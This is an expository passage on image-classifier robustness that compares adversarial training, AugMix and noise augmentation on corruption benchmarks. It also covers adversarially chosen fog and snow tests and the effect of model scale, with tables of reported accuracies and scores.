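Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, pointed out that earlier researchers had tested existing networks trained to withstand strong attacks, and that nobody had chosen the perturbation budget with corruptions in mind. Kireev et al. trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at many budgets. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.6% with ordinary training, 82.7% at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255.

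Adversarial training with a larger budget lowers clean accuracy more, and that loss carries over to corrupted images. On the mildest fog in CIFAR-10-C, which hardly affects an ordinary network, the adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues tested got 86.8% right, against 94.9% for an ordinary one. A budget of 1/255 lowers clean accuracy by less than two points and keeps most of the benefit on noise and blur. At 8/255, whether the training helps overall seems to depend on the network, since Ford and colleagues found a gain with a larger one.

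The dataset also matters. Kireev and colleagues repeated the search on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, and picked the best budget for each method.

| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Clean, ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |
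| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix with its consistency loss | 95.0% | 88.6% | 88.4% | 59.3% |

On ImageNet-100, the best adversarial training gained less than one point. Tuning the budget therefore removes the harm that Rusak and colleagues found but brings little benefit. Telling apart a hundred or a thousand classes probably takes more fine detail than telling apart ten, and adversarial training discourages a network from using fine detail. ImageNet-C's fog is also much denser than CIFAR-10-C's, so a network that is weak in fog loses more accuracy on ImageNet-C.

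Even with a tuned budget, adversarial training lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. AugMix did better on both datasets and lost almost no clean accuracy. Adversarial training may be most useful as an addition to other methods. Kireev and colleagues developed a variant that perturbs the values inside the network as well as the pixels. Adding it to AugMix with its consistency loss raised accuracy from 88.6% to 89.6% on CIFAR-10-C and from 59.3% to 61.1% on ImageNet-100-C. They chose the budgets using the test corruptions, which slightly favours their method, but they report the same results when choosing them on the benchmark's extra corruptions.

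Adversarial training helps with surprisingly small budgets. The best $\ell_2$ budget on CIFAR-10 was 0.1, while the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C change an image by at least ten times as much. Kireev and colleagues compared this with training on Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.05, which has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 2.8. When every training image had noise of that strength, the network adapted to it, and its loss was higher for both weaker and stronger noise. Leaving half of the training images clean largely fixed this for noise and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. Adversarial training trains on the worst change within the budget, so it also covers smaller changes.

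### Fog and snow chosen to fool the model

The benchmark draws its fog at random, but a program can search for the fog pattern that a particular model handles worst. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built such tests for ImageNet networks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. The search adjusts the numbers used to generate the cloud map for fog, and the brightness and direction of randomly placed flakes for snow. The picture still looks like a foggy or snowy photograph. In their examples, random fog and snow barely affected the classifier, but the chosen patterns made it misclassify images with high confidence. The chosen snowflakes were fainter than the random ones, so heavier snow isn't necessarily harder to classify.

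A network's score against each attack is its total accuracy at six attack strengths, divided by the same total for networks trained against that attack and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means it does as well as those networks. None of the networks in this table trained on adversarial examples. The column for small pixel changes gives the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

| Network | Small pixel changes | Chosen fog | Chosen snow |
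|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 15.8 | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 2.9 | 16.2 | 12.5 |
| ResNet-50, Patch Gaussian | 4.5 | 23.9 | 10.5 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 6.1 | 28.6 | 24.7 |

AugMix nearly doubled the fog score and doubled the snow score, but the network still did far worse than specialist networks trained against those attacks. Ordinary adversarial training on $\ell_2$ changes greatly improved scores against every attack in the suite except fog. Increasing the $\ell_\infty$ training budget eventually reduced robustness to other attacks. When the budget rose from 4 to 32 brightness steps, the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over the six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

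Kang and colleagues didn't include a network trained on random fog in their comparison, so their results don't settle whether such training would protect against fog chosen to fool the network. There is reason to doubt that it would, because a 256 by 256 cloud map contains about 65,000 random numbers, and a random draw will almost never set them all to values that hurt a particular network. Training on random fog would therefore show the network few of the patterns that an adversarial search would find. The model-based training of Robey and colleagues comes closer to adversarial training by drawing several versions of the weather and training on the worst, but the worst of a few draws is still much milder than the result of a search.

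Nobody can control the pattern of real fog around a car. Kang and colleagues offer adversarially chosen fog patterns as a stress test for a car's camera, and a classifier that scores low on them may still have good average accuracy in fog.

### Larger models and more training data

Scale helps more with corruptions than with attacks that use a model's gradients. Kang and colleagues found that pre-training a ResNeXt-101 on about a billion images raised its score from 14.1 to 26.2 against adversarially chosen fog and from 12.4 to 20.3 against similarly chosen snow, but only from 2.5 to 3.0 against small $\ell_\infty$ changes.

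The 2025 study by Zimmerli and colleagues measures something closer to corruption robustness than to the "adversarial robustness" in its title. Its attacks are edits that require no knowledge of the model and involve no search for the worst case: changes of colour and contrast, geometric patterns laid over the picture, pasted objects, ImageNet-C's corruptions and ImageNet-R's paintings and toys. The study found that larger models fail less often and that the amount of training data matters little once model size is taken into account. Given the attacks used, these results are not evidence about PGD. Zimmerli and colleagues list gradient-based attacks as future work.

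Within those limits, the study suggests that careful data selection can substitute for a much larger dataset. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million selected images, had the lowest failure rate at 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close after training on about 155 times as many images. The type of training made less difference. The average failure rate was 27.9% for models trained with captions, 28.4% for models trained without labels, and 34.3% for models trained with labels.

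Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, half of them covered with coloured geometric patterns. The improvement carried over to patterns of other shapes, sizes and angles, but not to patterns in new colours. Six people who took a ten-class version of the test got more than 93% right at every pattern strength. At the highest strength, even the best models misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people could identify.

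Their review of earlier work found that scale helps more against attacks that do use gradients, provided that the networks train adversarially, meaning against the attack itself. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose with the size of the network and the amount of generated training data, and levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked pictures also fool people. Every network trained only on corruptions did much worse in the tests above.
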